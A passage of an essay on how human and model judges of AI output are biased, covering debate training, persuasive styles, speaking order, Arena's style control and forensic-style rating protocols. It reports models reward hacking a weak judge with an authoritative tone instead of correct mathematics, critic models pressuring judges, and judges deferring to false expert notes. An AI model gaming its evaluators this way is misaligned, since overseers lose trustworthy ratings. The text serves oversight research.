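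Different models may still make many of the same mistakes. *SLMJury*, which tested small models as judges, found that the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one judging model was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three leading language models made the same error in 82 of them. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people's errors overlapped less with a model's, which is an argument for keeping at least one person on the panel.

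### Training with an opponent

The debaters in all the experiments so far were people or models that had already been trained. The theory is about training, where a model has thousands of chances to learn what a judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate during training at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a version of RLHF in which a model gives the ratings. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well.

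They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether its final answer was right. In debate, another copy of the model being trained wrote a critique before the judge voted, and was rewarded with the share of votes that went against the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

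Without a critic, the judge's ratings kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to impress the judge with an authoritative tone and presentation, whether or not its mathematics was correct. The judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

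Debate's peak accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues rightly put more weight on the stability. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

One of their failed alternatives is directly relevant to ordinary RLHF, where raters usually compare two answers. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side than when it saw one at a time. The judge had begun to prefer solutions for reasons other than correctness.

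The critic was only as honest as its reward required. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode that instruction and they objected to nearly everything. In early trials with no limit on length, the critic overwhelmed the judge and accuracy collapsed, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words or fewer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, who describe the work in a blog post of the same title, compare the critic to a defence lawyer who must make the strongest possible case. They accept that it may lie, because the developer keeps only the model's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. They also admit that much of what it wrote was surface-level pressure on the judge, and that a word limit may suppress useful criticism too.

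A separate test suggests that the judge was a large part of the problem. When the researchers gave the critic the correct answers during training, it quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it learned only slowly to convince the judge of its conclusions. When they weakened the judge further, letting the first model reply to the critique helped. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that rebuttals add little, but they did not train their debaters, so a reply could matter for training even if it seldom changes a verdict afterwards.

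The result is encouraging for debate, but it involved no human judges and comes from mathematics, where a judge can often check a step. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules of the debate and audit the results, while models give the individual verdicts. Contextual bias could then still affect the auditors, and errors in the model judge would affect every answer it rated.

### A false report from an expert

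Model judges are also vulnerable to the kind of context that forensic laboratories try to withhold. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers recorded each judge's verdict, then ran the judge again with a short note claiming that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

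A false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the task. All four models were susceptible on all five sets of tasks. A casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about 10% of correct verdicts. Confident claims had more effect than tentative ones, and claims from an expert had more effect than claims from another AI judge. Asking the judge to check for a problem had much less effect than stating that the problem existed.

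The judges often had the evidence they needed but deferred to the expert. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but still marked the work as a failure because the expert had. In 67 to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated about as much as before, reached the right conclusion and then deferred. The smaller models more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. The Claude judges reversed slightly more often when they had investigated for longer, but this may be because harder tasks need more steps and leave more room for doubt.

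An instruction to ignore earlier verdicts and rely on the evidence cut harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5%. It also cut the share of wrong verdicts corrected after a note from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues consider this a serious drawback and argue that judges should weigh context properly rather than ignore it. But for a judge that is usually right, the instruction looks worthwhile. If a judge is right on 80 of 100 tasks and a note contradicts it on every one, it changes about 14 right verdicts to wrong ones and corrects 6 wrong ones. With the instruction, it changes 4 right verdicts and corrects about 2 wrong ones. Real reviewers would be right more often than these notes were, so ignoring them would do more harm.

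A developer could also avoid the choice by having a model judge the same work twice, once with the note and once in a new session without it. A human examiner who has heard about a confession cannot forget it, so this method works only with models. Brown and colleagues compared the two verdicts to measure the bias. As a safeguard, the same comparison would flag every case where the note changed the verdict, so that a person could check whether the note contained real evidence or only a claim. The verdict made without the note would also stay on record.

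## Persuasive style and speaking order in debates

A developer can withhold an expert's note from a judge, but a debater's style comes with the argument. Debate therefore has to rely on the opponent's reply to cancel the effect of a persuasive style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University, 2026) tested whether replies do this. In the study, 369 people judged debates about detective stories, which suit the test because each has a known culprit.

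### Separating persuasion from correctness

The researchers used four short mysteries. In one, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. One model accused the real thief, a guest whose high heels had left marks in the bedroom carpet, and another accused an innocent colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Each side spoke three times, first setting out facts, then accusing its suspect, and finally rebutting the other side. The debaters could use the whole story but were told not to invent anything. The judges read only the debate and earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they named the culprit.

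Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered versions, for 68 debates in total. In an altered version, one side argued in a style that targeted a known weakness in human judgment: anchoring on early information, overlooking fallacies, trusting jargon or mistaking length for quality. The other side's speeches stayed the same. The altered side accused the real culprit in half of the altered versions and the innocent suspect in the other half. Each person judged one debate.

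Altering both the true and false sides matters because overall accuracy can hide the effect of style. Suppose that judges of plain debates are right half the time, and that a style adds ten percentage points to the chance that judges pick the side using it. Accuracy rises to 60% when the true side uses the style and falls to 40% when the false side does, so the average is still 50%. The actual results were similar. Based on a calculation from the published figures, people were right about 51% of the time on both the plain and the altered debates. If the researchers had altered only the true side, the same styles would have seemed to help judges find the truth.

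They measured the effect with a formula much like the one for persuasive answers in RLHF:

P(first speaker's side chosen) = σ(α + βX)

Here X is 1 if the first speaker's side has the altered style, −1 if the second speaker's side has it, and 0 if neither does. A positive β means that judges are more likely to vote for a side when it has that style, whether or not that side is right. The estimate for β was 0.37, enough to raise an undecided judge's probability of voting for that side from 50% to 59%.

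### How much the style mattered

People chose the first speaker's side 67% of the time when that side had the altered style and 50% of the time when the second speaker's side had it. The average shift towards the altered side was half that gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers registered this hypothesis before collecting the data, which makes this result more credible than the study's other results.

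The estimated effects of the individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and none was statistically significant. This is unsurprising, because only 72 to 76 people saw each style. Even if every style shifted verdicts by 8.6 points, a group that size would produce a significant result only about one time in three. The study is therefore decent evidence that such styles work in general, but it can't reliably show which works best. Length is the least clear case, because the longer side also differed in content, so a judge could reasonably have preferred it.

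In the plain debates, the 72 judges chose the first speaker's side 71% of the time, slightly more often than judges did when that side had the altered style. Compared with a plain debate, the styles seem to have helped only the second speaker. This may be due to chance, since the comparison group was small, but it leaves open whether a persuasive style adds much for a side that is already ahead.

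The researchers also never gave both sides the same style. If a developer rewarded models for winning debates, both debaters could learn whatever style attracts votes, and much of the advantage might cancel out. Judges would still have to read two long or jargon-filled cases instead of two plain ones, and nobody has measured how that would affect their accuracy.

### Styles that the researchers selected and requested

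Before recruiting anyone, Liu and colleagues showed every debate to six language models. They kept an altered version only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6-point effect was therefore measured on styles that had already swayed a model, and a random sample of jargon or padding would probably affect people less.

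A model in training might have a larger effect on judges. Its reward would favor whatever worked on the actual judges over thousands of attempts, whereas Liu and colleagues' selection used other models in place of people. But Liu and colleagues told the debaters which styles to use, so their results do not show that training would produce those styles. However, training can produce persuasive habits nobody asked for, such as the authoritative tone that Kenton and colleagues' model learned.

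The setting also limits how widely the result applies, because guesses about motive and character help with detective stories and the judges could not look anything up. The study had no group that judged the stories without a debate, so it does not contradict the earlier findings that debate can help people overall.

### Whether the first speaker has an advantage

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% versus 32%. If speaking order has this much influence, it matters more than any of the styles.

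Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order because the order varied between stories, but it never varied within one. The true side always spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and the necklace, and always second in those about a missing briefcase and a stolen trophy. Any other difference between the two pairs of stories would therefore look like an effect of speaking order.

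The table compares the judges with visitors to the website that published the mysteries. These visitors read the full stories and voted on the suspects. The third column gives the culprit's share of the "guilty" votes that the two accused suspects received. The last column covers only the 242 judges whose explanations the researchers analysed.

| Story | True side spoke | Culprit's share of readers' votes | Debate judges who were right |
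|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | First | 84% | 72% |
| Necklace | First | 53% | 66% |
| Briefcase | Second | 58% | 29% |
| Trophy | Second | 86% | 51% |

The published significance test counts 369 separate judgments, but only four stories vary the speaking order. If order made no difference and the stories varied only in difficulty, the true side would still speak first in both of the two easiest stories one time in six by chance. The evidence for an order effect is therefore far weaker than the reported probability of less than one in a thousand suggests.

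The readers' votes give some support to an order effect. People who had the full text did not find the briefcase and trophy stories harder on average, yet the debate judges did much worse on them. The six models did no worse on them either, giving 8 right answers out of 12 on the plain debates, compared with 5 out of 12 for the other two stories. However, the debaters may have argued less convincingly for the culprit in the briefcase and trophy stories, in a way that influenced people more than models.

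The first speaker plausibly has an advantage, since they introduce the case to a judge who knows nothing about it. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports a similar pattern among models that discuss a question in turn. When a strong model spoke first instead of last, it had more influence on the group's answer, and the group was more accurate. But those models were influencing each other, not a human judge. The 22-point gap among people is a reason to run a proper test, in which different judges see the same debate in opposite orders. Until then, a developer can easily guard against the problem by randomising the speaking order.

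### Noticing the style

After giving a verdict, the judges answered questions about bias in the debate. Of the 297 who had read an altered debate, 88 (30%) correctly identified the altered side. Those 88 had chosen the altered side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

Spotting a manipulative style may not protect people from it. Readers were asked about bias after they gave their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side has a reason to call it biased. Some of the 88 were probably also guessing, because 49% of the people who read a plain debate reported bias in it, compared with 55% of those who read an altered one. The people who identified the altered side were no more accurate than the rest (52% against 51%), since distrusting a style does not help a judge when the side that uses it is right half the time.

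Experience did not help either. People who said they knew the particular bias well followed the altered side as often as others did. Those very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those with little familiarity, though that difference was barely significant.

### Citing physical evidence

Liu and colleagues sorted the judges' written explanations by main reason. Judges who relied on physical evidence, such as the marks in the carpet, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. The researchers suggest that directing judges towards such evidence might help, but acknowledge that the difficulty of the stories limits this conclusion.

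Of the 56 people who cited physical evidence, 53 had judged the quarterback or necklace story, where accuracy was high anyway. Within those two stories the gap is smaller: 77% of people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 61% of the others. All of that gap comes from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the quarterback story, 63% of people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 76% of the others.

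The solution to the necklace story depends on a physical clue, so people who mentioned the clue tended to solve it. They may also have picked the culprit for some other reason and mentioned the carpet when they had to explain their choice. Attention to physical evidence did not protect people from style either. Among people who cited it in altered debates, 69% chose the altered side, slightly more than the 62% of all people who explained their verdicts.

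### Checklists and scoring criteria

Liu and colleagues propose that judges rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. They say that checklists in courts and scoring rubrics in competitive debate have made judges more consistent.

Explicit criteria can reduce differences between judges. US federal judges used to give quite different sentences for similar sets of cases. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, estimated that the expected difference in average sentence between two typical judges fell from about 17% to 11% after federal sentencing guidelines took effect. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, found that the differences doubled after a court decision made the guidelines advisory, although prosecutors' choice of charges probably accounts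 for part of the disparity. This suggests that criteria reduce differences more when judges have to follow them.

However, judges can be consistent without being accurate. If they share a bad criterion, they will agree with each other and still be wrong, and a reward model will learn their error.

Experiments with mock jurors come closer to testing accuracy. Since 2012, courts in New Jersey have instructed jurors on how memory fails and what makes an eyewitness's identification of a suspect reliable. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, showed 335 people a filmed murder trial with either a strong or a weak identification, then gave them either this instruction or a standard one. They also describe an experiment by Pawlenko and colleagues, who used 24 slides to teach students about the same subject.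 Helm (2021), in *Evaluating witness testimony*, gave some of her 411 participants a fuller explanation, with examples from research, before they read the evidence. The table shows the share of guilty verdicts without and with each form of guidance. In the first two rows, participants without the guidance received a standard instruction.

| Guidance | Weak evidence, without and with | Strong evidence, without and with |
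|---|---|---|
| New Jersey instruction | 23%, 9% | 26%, 12% |
| Slides | About 30%, 16% | About 30%, 55% |
| Helm's explanation | 41%, 24% | 72%, 73% |

The New Jersey instruction made jurors doubt every identification equally. In signal detection terms, their criterion rose from about 0.7 to 1.3, while their ability to tell strong evidence from weak hardly changed. *Henderson Instructions* reports the same general scepticism in a test of the New Jersey instructions with 468 adults. The slides and Helm's explanation did better, apparently because they taught people how to apply the advice. Helm's evidence is less firm than the table suggests, since the difference between the explanation's effects on weak and strong cases just missed statistical significance. A basic warning given at the same point in her experiment did not significantly change verdicts, so early timing alone is probably not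 enough.

General scepticism would be even less useful in a debate, because a judge has to choose one of the two sides, whereas a juror who doubts a witness can acquit. A checklist that only warns about jargon and length would push judges towards the plainer speaker, who may be wrong. Much the same happened in the Brown study, where people who identified the altered side chose it less often but did not become more accurate.

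A series of questions that leads to a decision may work better than a warning. The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors* concludes that such series, called routes to verdict, do more than written directions to help jurors apply legal tests. But applying a test correctly only helps if the test separates true claims from false ones.

Rubrics from competitive debate do not reliably favour the side that is right. Liu and colleagues used one to check the quality of their debates. A model scored each side on clarity, organisation, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct, and both sides had to earn at least 27 points out of 30. Every debate in the study met this standard, so a side that accused an innocent person or argued from fallacies could still earn 90% of the marks. People might apply the rubric more strictly than the model did, but its categories reward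 good debating, and a skilled debater can argue well for a false conclusion.

It would be more useful to ask questions that require the judge to reconsider the facts, such as which piece of evidence would be hard to explain if this side were wrong. To test whether these questions help, researchers could give them to a random half of the judges and vary both the speaking order and which side uses the persuasive style.

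## Correcting for rater error after the ratings are collected

A checklist is meant to improve a verdict before the judge gives it. Developers can also accept that some ratings will be biased and correct for them afterwards, by subtracting the estimated effect of a bias or by giving suspect ratings less weight. One proposal for debate leaves the errors in place and changes the rules so that an honest debater can often win anyway. These methods spare raters the extra steps of sequential unmasking, and a public website already uses subtraction every day.

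### Subtracting the effect of style from votes

Arena began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names only after the vote, and its rankings exclude votes from people who already knew them. This keeps the names from biasing the results, just as a forensic laboratory hides a confession from an examiner to prevent bias. But the site can't hide an answer's length or layout, and both influenced votes.

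LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, describes style control, a correction for the effect of an answer's style on votes. The ordinary ranking comes from fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, which gives each model one score. Style control adds terms for four features of the answers: length, headings, bold text and lists.

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

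Here r_A and r_B are the models' scores, each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the strength of that feature's effect on votes. Each difference is divided by the two answers' combined total for that feature, so 20 extra tokens count as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60) but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. The regression can separate style from the models' scores because the same model writes longer answers than its opponent in some contests and shorter ones in others.

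Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally good models, a one-unit advantage in length on the site's normalised scale raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The same advantage in lists raises it to just under 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. Each coefficient therefore depends on which other features the analyst includes.

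Five models had tied for sixth place in the original ranking. The table shows where they ended up.

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

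The models that fell in these shifts may still have deserved their votes. Explaining its reasoning step by step may make a model's answer both longer and better, and the regression will then count some of the improvement as style. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it wanted to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, according to its description of its data. It has also had to keep revising the correction. In August 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. It returned the search ranking to the formula without style control while it studied the difference.

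In March 2026 the site began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these contests showed two new biases. They favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. The site added a term to the regression to correct for each bias. The second bias suggests that hiding a model's name is not enough to hide its origin. Models from one company may write alike. They may also continue each other's work more smoothly, in which case part of the advantage is deserved.

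Some of the site's newer rankings depend less on votes. One, from June 2026, follows what people do while an AI agent works for them, such as downloading its files, objecting or asking it to try again. Another, from October, tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task.

### When style is part of quality

Subtracting the effect of style from ratings corrects them only if style's influence on raters is an error. LMSYS concedes that what counts as a distorting factor "is to some extent up to our interpretation". For example, a cook who votes for a recipe because its numbered list makes it easier to follow has not made a mistake.

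Arena's later analysis of tone gives a clearer example. It used a model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, which suggests that users favor cheerful answers. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to users who ask for abuse, with requests such as "Roast me". An insulting reply is correct for these requests, so a formula that subtracts the effect of tone across all votes would misjudge it.

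Style matters to an overall preference but not to whether a medical claim is true, and a single vote mixes the two judgments. Style control is therefore best understood as estimating which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. This estimate is useful, but it does not measure which model is more accurate.

Publishing two rankings lets readers choose the one they need, but a developer training on a single reward has to decide how much style should count. Collecting separate ratings for accuracy and presentation would make that decision explicit, though good presentation could still raise the accuracy ratings. Users' enjoyment is not enough to guide the decision, since users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

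### Giving less weight to suspect comparisons

Errors of reasoning are harder for a program to count than headings. In a famous experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most said she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes using an AI judge to spot such errors in preference data, so that the reward model learns less from them.

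The method relies on a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with a reliability parameter:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

This β is not the strength of a persuasive feature, as it was earlier, but how consistently raters choose the better answer. At β = 0 they choose at random. Developers usually give every comparison the same β, whereas this method calculates one for each:

β = σ(k(θ − D))

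D is the AI judge's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a bias, θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls around θ. The main experiment used θ = 0.4 and k = 30, which makes the formula almost an on-off switch. β is nearly 1 for a choice with D = 0.2 and about 0.002 for one with D = 0.6.

The researchers used simulated raters instead of people. They took questions designed to elicit 29 kinds of bias and reduced each to two options, the right answer and a typical biased one. The simulated raters usually preferred the biased answer, and the researchers trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on these preferences. The table shows how often the trained model gave the right answer.

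| Labels favouring the biased answer | Same β for every comparison | β adjusted for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The untrained model scored 42.4%, so the method improved the model even though most of the labels were wrong. Guessing between two options, however, would score about 50%. On a second, much smaller dataset, the adjusted model scored 49.2%, no better than guessing, while models with a fixed β scored 9 to 10%.

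No fixed β helped because, when all labels share one β, the reward model favours the answer that most labels chose, whether that β is 0.1 or 1. Suppose a question has three biased labels and one correct label, and the reward model starts by scoring both answers equally. Each label pulls the scores towards its own answer in proportion to its β, so the correct answer ends up ahead only if its label has more than three times the β of each biased label. For the same reason, the method failed when the AI judge assessed only whether a question was likely to cause bias, because the correct and biased labels for that question then got the same β.

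Success therefore depends on how well the AI judge recognises each kind of bias. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 kinds that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds where it was close to guessing. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each kind, because on some kinds it was wrong more often than right and the researchers had to reverse its verdicts.

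If the AI judge can identify which answer is biased, it is unclear what the human ratings add. The researchers compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with training directly on the AI judge's verdicts. The missing comparison would show whether the method corrects human judgment or mostly replaces it. An answer persuasive enough to fool both the raters and the AI judge would keep its full weight.

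The researchers recognise that letting a model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. Their defence is that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the Linda problem, which has a logically correct answer. It is much weaker for tone or values, where a preference marked as biased may only differ from the model's judgement.

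### Debates that tolerate some wrong answers

Both methods so far require someone to identify the bias. In 2025 Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI proposed a form of debate for cases where nobody knows which of people's answers are wrong. It assumes that people wrongly answer at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ.

In this debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Their arguments eventually depend on people's answers to small questions. Bob may choose a rule that rejects at most a fraction ε of such questions, and may then replace people's answers to the rejected questions with any others. When both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her argument holds under every set of errors of that size.

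For example, if Alice's case depends on one human judgment of a rare kind, Bob can reject it and win. If she has three independent lines of evidence and Bob can't reject all three without exceeding the limit, she wins. The protocol therefore protects against hidden errors but makes some true claims impossible to establish.

The assumption is stronger than it sounds, because it depends on which questions people are asked. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they meet in ordinary life, but debaters could use judge hacking to steer every debate into that 1% without violating the assumption. A developer can observe the questions that trained debaters raise and could measure people's error rate on those, but nobody has a good reason to expect people to be right about 99% of them.

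Bob's rule also has to cover every possible question, which makes it far too large to write down. Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob, named Cliff, to decide whether to reject each question as it arises. Cliff returns to its original state after every answer, so earlier answers can't influence later ones. The developer tests Cliff on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. Cliff would have to work out much of its strategy before the debate began, which Irving accepts could be very hard.

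Readers of the proposal asked how anyone could choose ε without knowing the correct answers. One suggestion in reply was to compare ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The second option "isn't amazing", according to the reply, since it bases ε on when useful progress stops rather than on how often people are wrong.

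A further objection arises when we replace the human judge with an imaginary oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. Bob could reject every relevant one and stay within the limit, so Alice could win only by proving her case without the oracle. Human judges could be equally useless if μ covers all the questions people ordinarily answer, because any one debate involves so few of them.

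### Auditing raters and measuring judges

Developers usually check a reward model against human comparisons held out from its training. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, this check can't reveal a bias that the raters share. If the same group of raters supplied both the training and the held-out comparisons, a reward model that copies their bias will score well.

One proposal is to audit the raters' condition as well as their answers. A developer who knows who gave each rating and when could check whether raters' preferences drift during a long session or after a run of distressing material. The analysis would have to allow for changes in topic, model and instructions. If preferences stayed stable after those adjustments, the idea that stress distorts ratings would lose support.

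Companies rarely publish such records, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also designed a test for finished models. It uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. They predict that strained raters reward immediate and unconditional comfort. A model trained on such ratings should offer more of that comfort on distressing prompts, while a model trained to be generally warm should be warmer on all prompts. They plan a pilot on three training stages of Tulu 3, a public model, and have no results yet. Even a clear pattern would not show that raters' stress caused it, because the stages also differ in their data and training methods.

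Researchers could use signal detection theory to measure debate judges more precisely. A judge would mark each small claim in a debate as true or false and give a confidence level, instead of only naming a winner. Researchers could then use the claims with known answers to calculate the judge's sensitivity and check whether the judge is more confident when right. This would identify judges who are confident but can't tell true claims from false ones, and show which kinds of claim mislead them.

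Such measurements allow a simple correction. If H and F are again the shares of right and wrong answers that raters accept, then:

share of answers that are right = (share accepted − F) / (H − F)

Suppose that raters accept 80% of right answers (H) and 40% of wrong ones (F). If they accept 60% of a model's answers, the formula gives (0.6 − 0.4)/(0.8 − 0.4), so half of the answers are right. The formula doesn't identify which half, so it can correct an estimate of the model's accuracy but not the individual labels that train the model.

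### Biases that appear during training

H and F describe how raters respond to one version of a model. Further training can raise F, as it did in the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues. Suppose that F rises from 40% to 65% in the example above while the model still gets half its answers right. Raters now accept 72.5% of its answers. A developer who uses the old value of F will calculate an accuracy of 81% and conclude that training has worked very well.

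Subtracting a known bias has a similar weakness. If raters respond to both length and tone, and a developer removes only the effect of length, the model can still raise its reward by changing its tone. Optimisation will favour whichever feature the correction has missed. Irving's proposal requires a limit on how common rater errors are, though nobody has to identify them. Training the debaters can also change how common those errors are.

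Style control changes Arena's ranking but not the votes, so developers who train on the votes have to make their own corrections. Arena's history suggests that this is a practical problem. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows companies to test several unreleased versions of a model anonymously and receive conversation data from the tests. The site also shares some users' feedback with developers, according to *How It Works*.

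In April 2025 Arena criticised Meta for not making clear that the version of Llama 4 on the site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). By then, style control already covered length and formatting. When the site added emojis and tone, this model and Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. This shows that the first list of features had missed something that influenced votes, and the site has since had to add two more. The analysis only found a correlation, so it doesn't prove that Meta's customisation taught the model to exploit tone.

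## A rating protocol based on sequential unmasking, and the objections to it

A developer has to know which feature of the answers caused a bias to subtract it from the ratings. Sequential unmasking requires less knowledge, because it protects a rater's first judgment from anything the rater has not yet seen. But any protocol for human raters of AI is still an inference from forensic practice and experiments on related tasks.

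### How rating differs from forensic work

The cases differ most in whether anyone can remove the biasing information. The last two rows of the table describe how a developer could handle AI ratings and debates, and current practice may differ.

| Case | What the person decides | Biasing information | Can anyone remove it? | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Whether a suspect left a mark | Suspect's print, case story, colleague's verdict | The print can only come later; the rest can stay hidden | A second examiner, who in the Mayfield case knew the first result |
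| Mixed DNA sample | Who could have contributed | Suspect's profile, a plea bargain | The profile can only come later; the plea bargain can stay hidden | A second analyst, ideally one who knows nothing about the case |
| Handwriting | Whether a suspect wrote a document | Suspect's handwriting | It can only come later | A second examiner, ideally unaware of the first result |
| Face recognition search | Whether any candidate is the culprit | Program's scores, candidates' histories | Both can stay hidden | The person is the check on the program |
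| AI answer | Whether the answer is accurate | Model's name, other ratings, tone and argument | Names and ratings can stay hidden; tone and argument can only come later | A second rater who sees none of the first rater's work |
| AI debate | Which side is right | Speaking order, other votes, each side's style | Order can vary and votes can stay hidden; style remains | Several judges who vote separately |

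*Evaluating the validity of testimony* recommends that a handwriting expert study the disputed document before seeing the suspect's writing. An AI rater can likewise study the question before seeing the answer.

The comparison with fingerprint examination has limits. Unlike a fingerprint, an AI response can argue for a conclusion. A fingerprint also stays the same however examiners work, whereas training can adapt a model to its raters. Examiners are specialists, while raters may face questions they could not answer alone and often have only minutes for each one.

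Forensic analysis and AI rating also need different things from a procedure. A forensic laboratory has to get every case right, because one false match can put an innocent person in prison. An AI developer can tolerate many scattered rating mistakes, but not a tendency among raters to make the same one. Using a slow, careful procedure on a sample of ratings may therefore be enough for a developer.

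### How developers collect ratings now

Developers publish little about how their raters work. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and notes that as of 2026 nobody has released an open model with fully open human preference data. Researchers have paid limited attention to the data and values that go into alignment, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), an audit of public documents from six model projects at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba.

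The course notes *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025) describe how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine outputs per prompt for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, with written guidelines on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template from Mercor, a company that supplies raters, similarly asks for helpful, accurate and safe responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, reports that an earlier project improved quality by giving annotators fuller guidelines, more examples and more training.

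These accounts are mostly about who the raters are and what they should value. Better guidelines can define what "helpful" means, but in the forensic experiments, instructions alone did little to stop people from following biasing information.

Two research teams have controlled the order in which people see information. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,516 judgments from 599 people on whether AI agents had shared private information in messages. Annotators compared two messages, marked what each leaked or left out, chose the better one and explained why. After they had answered, the website showed them an AI-written list of what each message contained, which gave no opinion on privacy, and they could change their answers. The researchers trained small models on the results, so the procedure is practical for real training projects. They did not compare this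 order with any other.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter order to check an automated grader of business-school answers. Three annotators wrote their own marking criteria before seeing a model's answer, graded the answer, and only then saw the automated criteria and score. On the ten answers that all three graded, only 40% of their scores came within ten percentage points of the automated score. Yet the annotators called the automated grading acceptable or mainly acceptable 96% of the time.

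An open-ended answer can have more than one reasonable mark, so this does not prove that the annotators deferred to the automated scores. But if the annotators had only reviewed those scores, the researchers would have seen near-total approval and missed the disagreement.

### Trials outside AI rating

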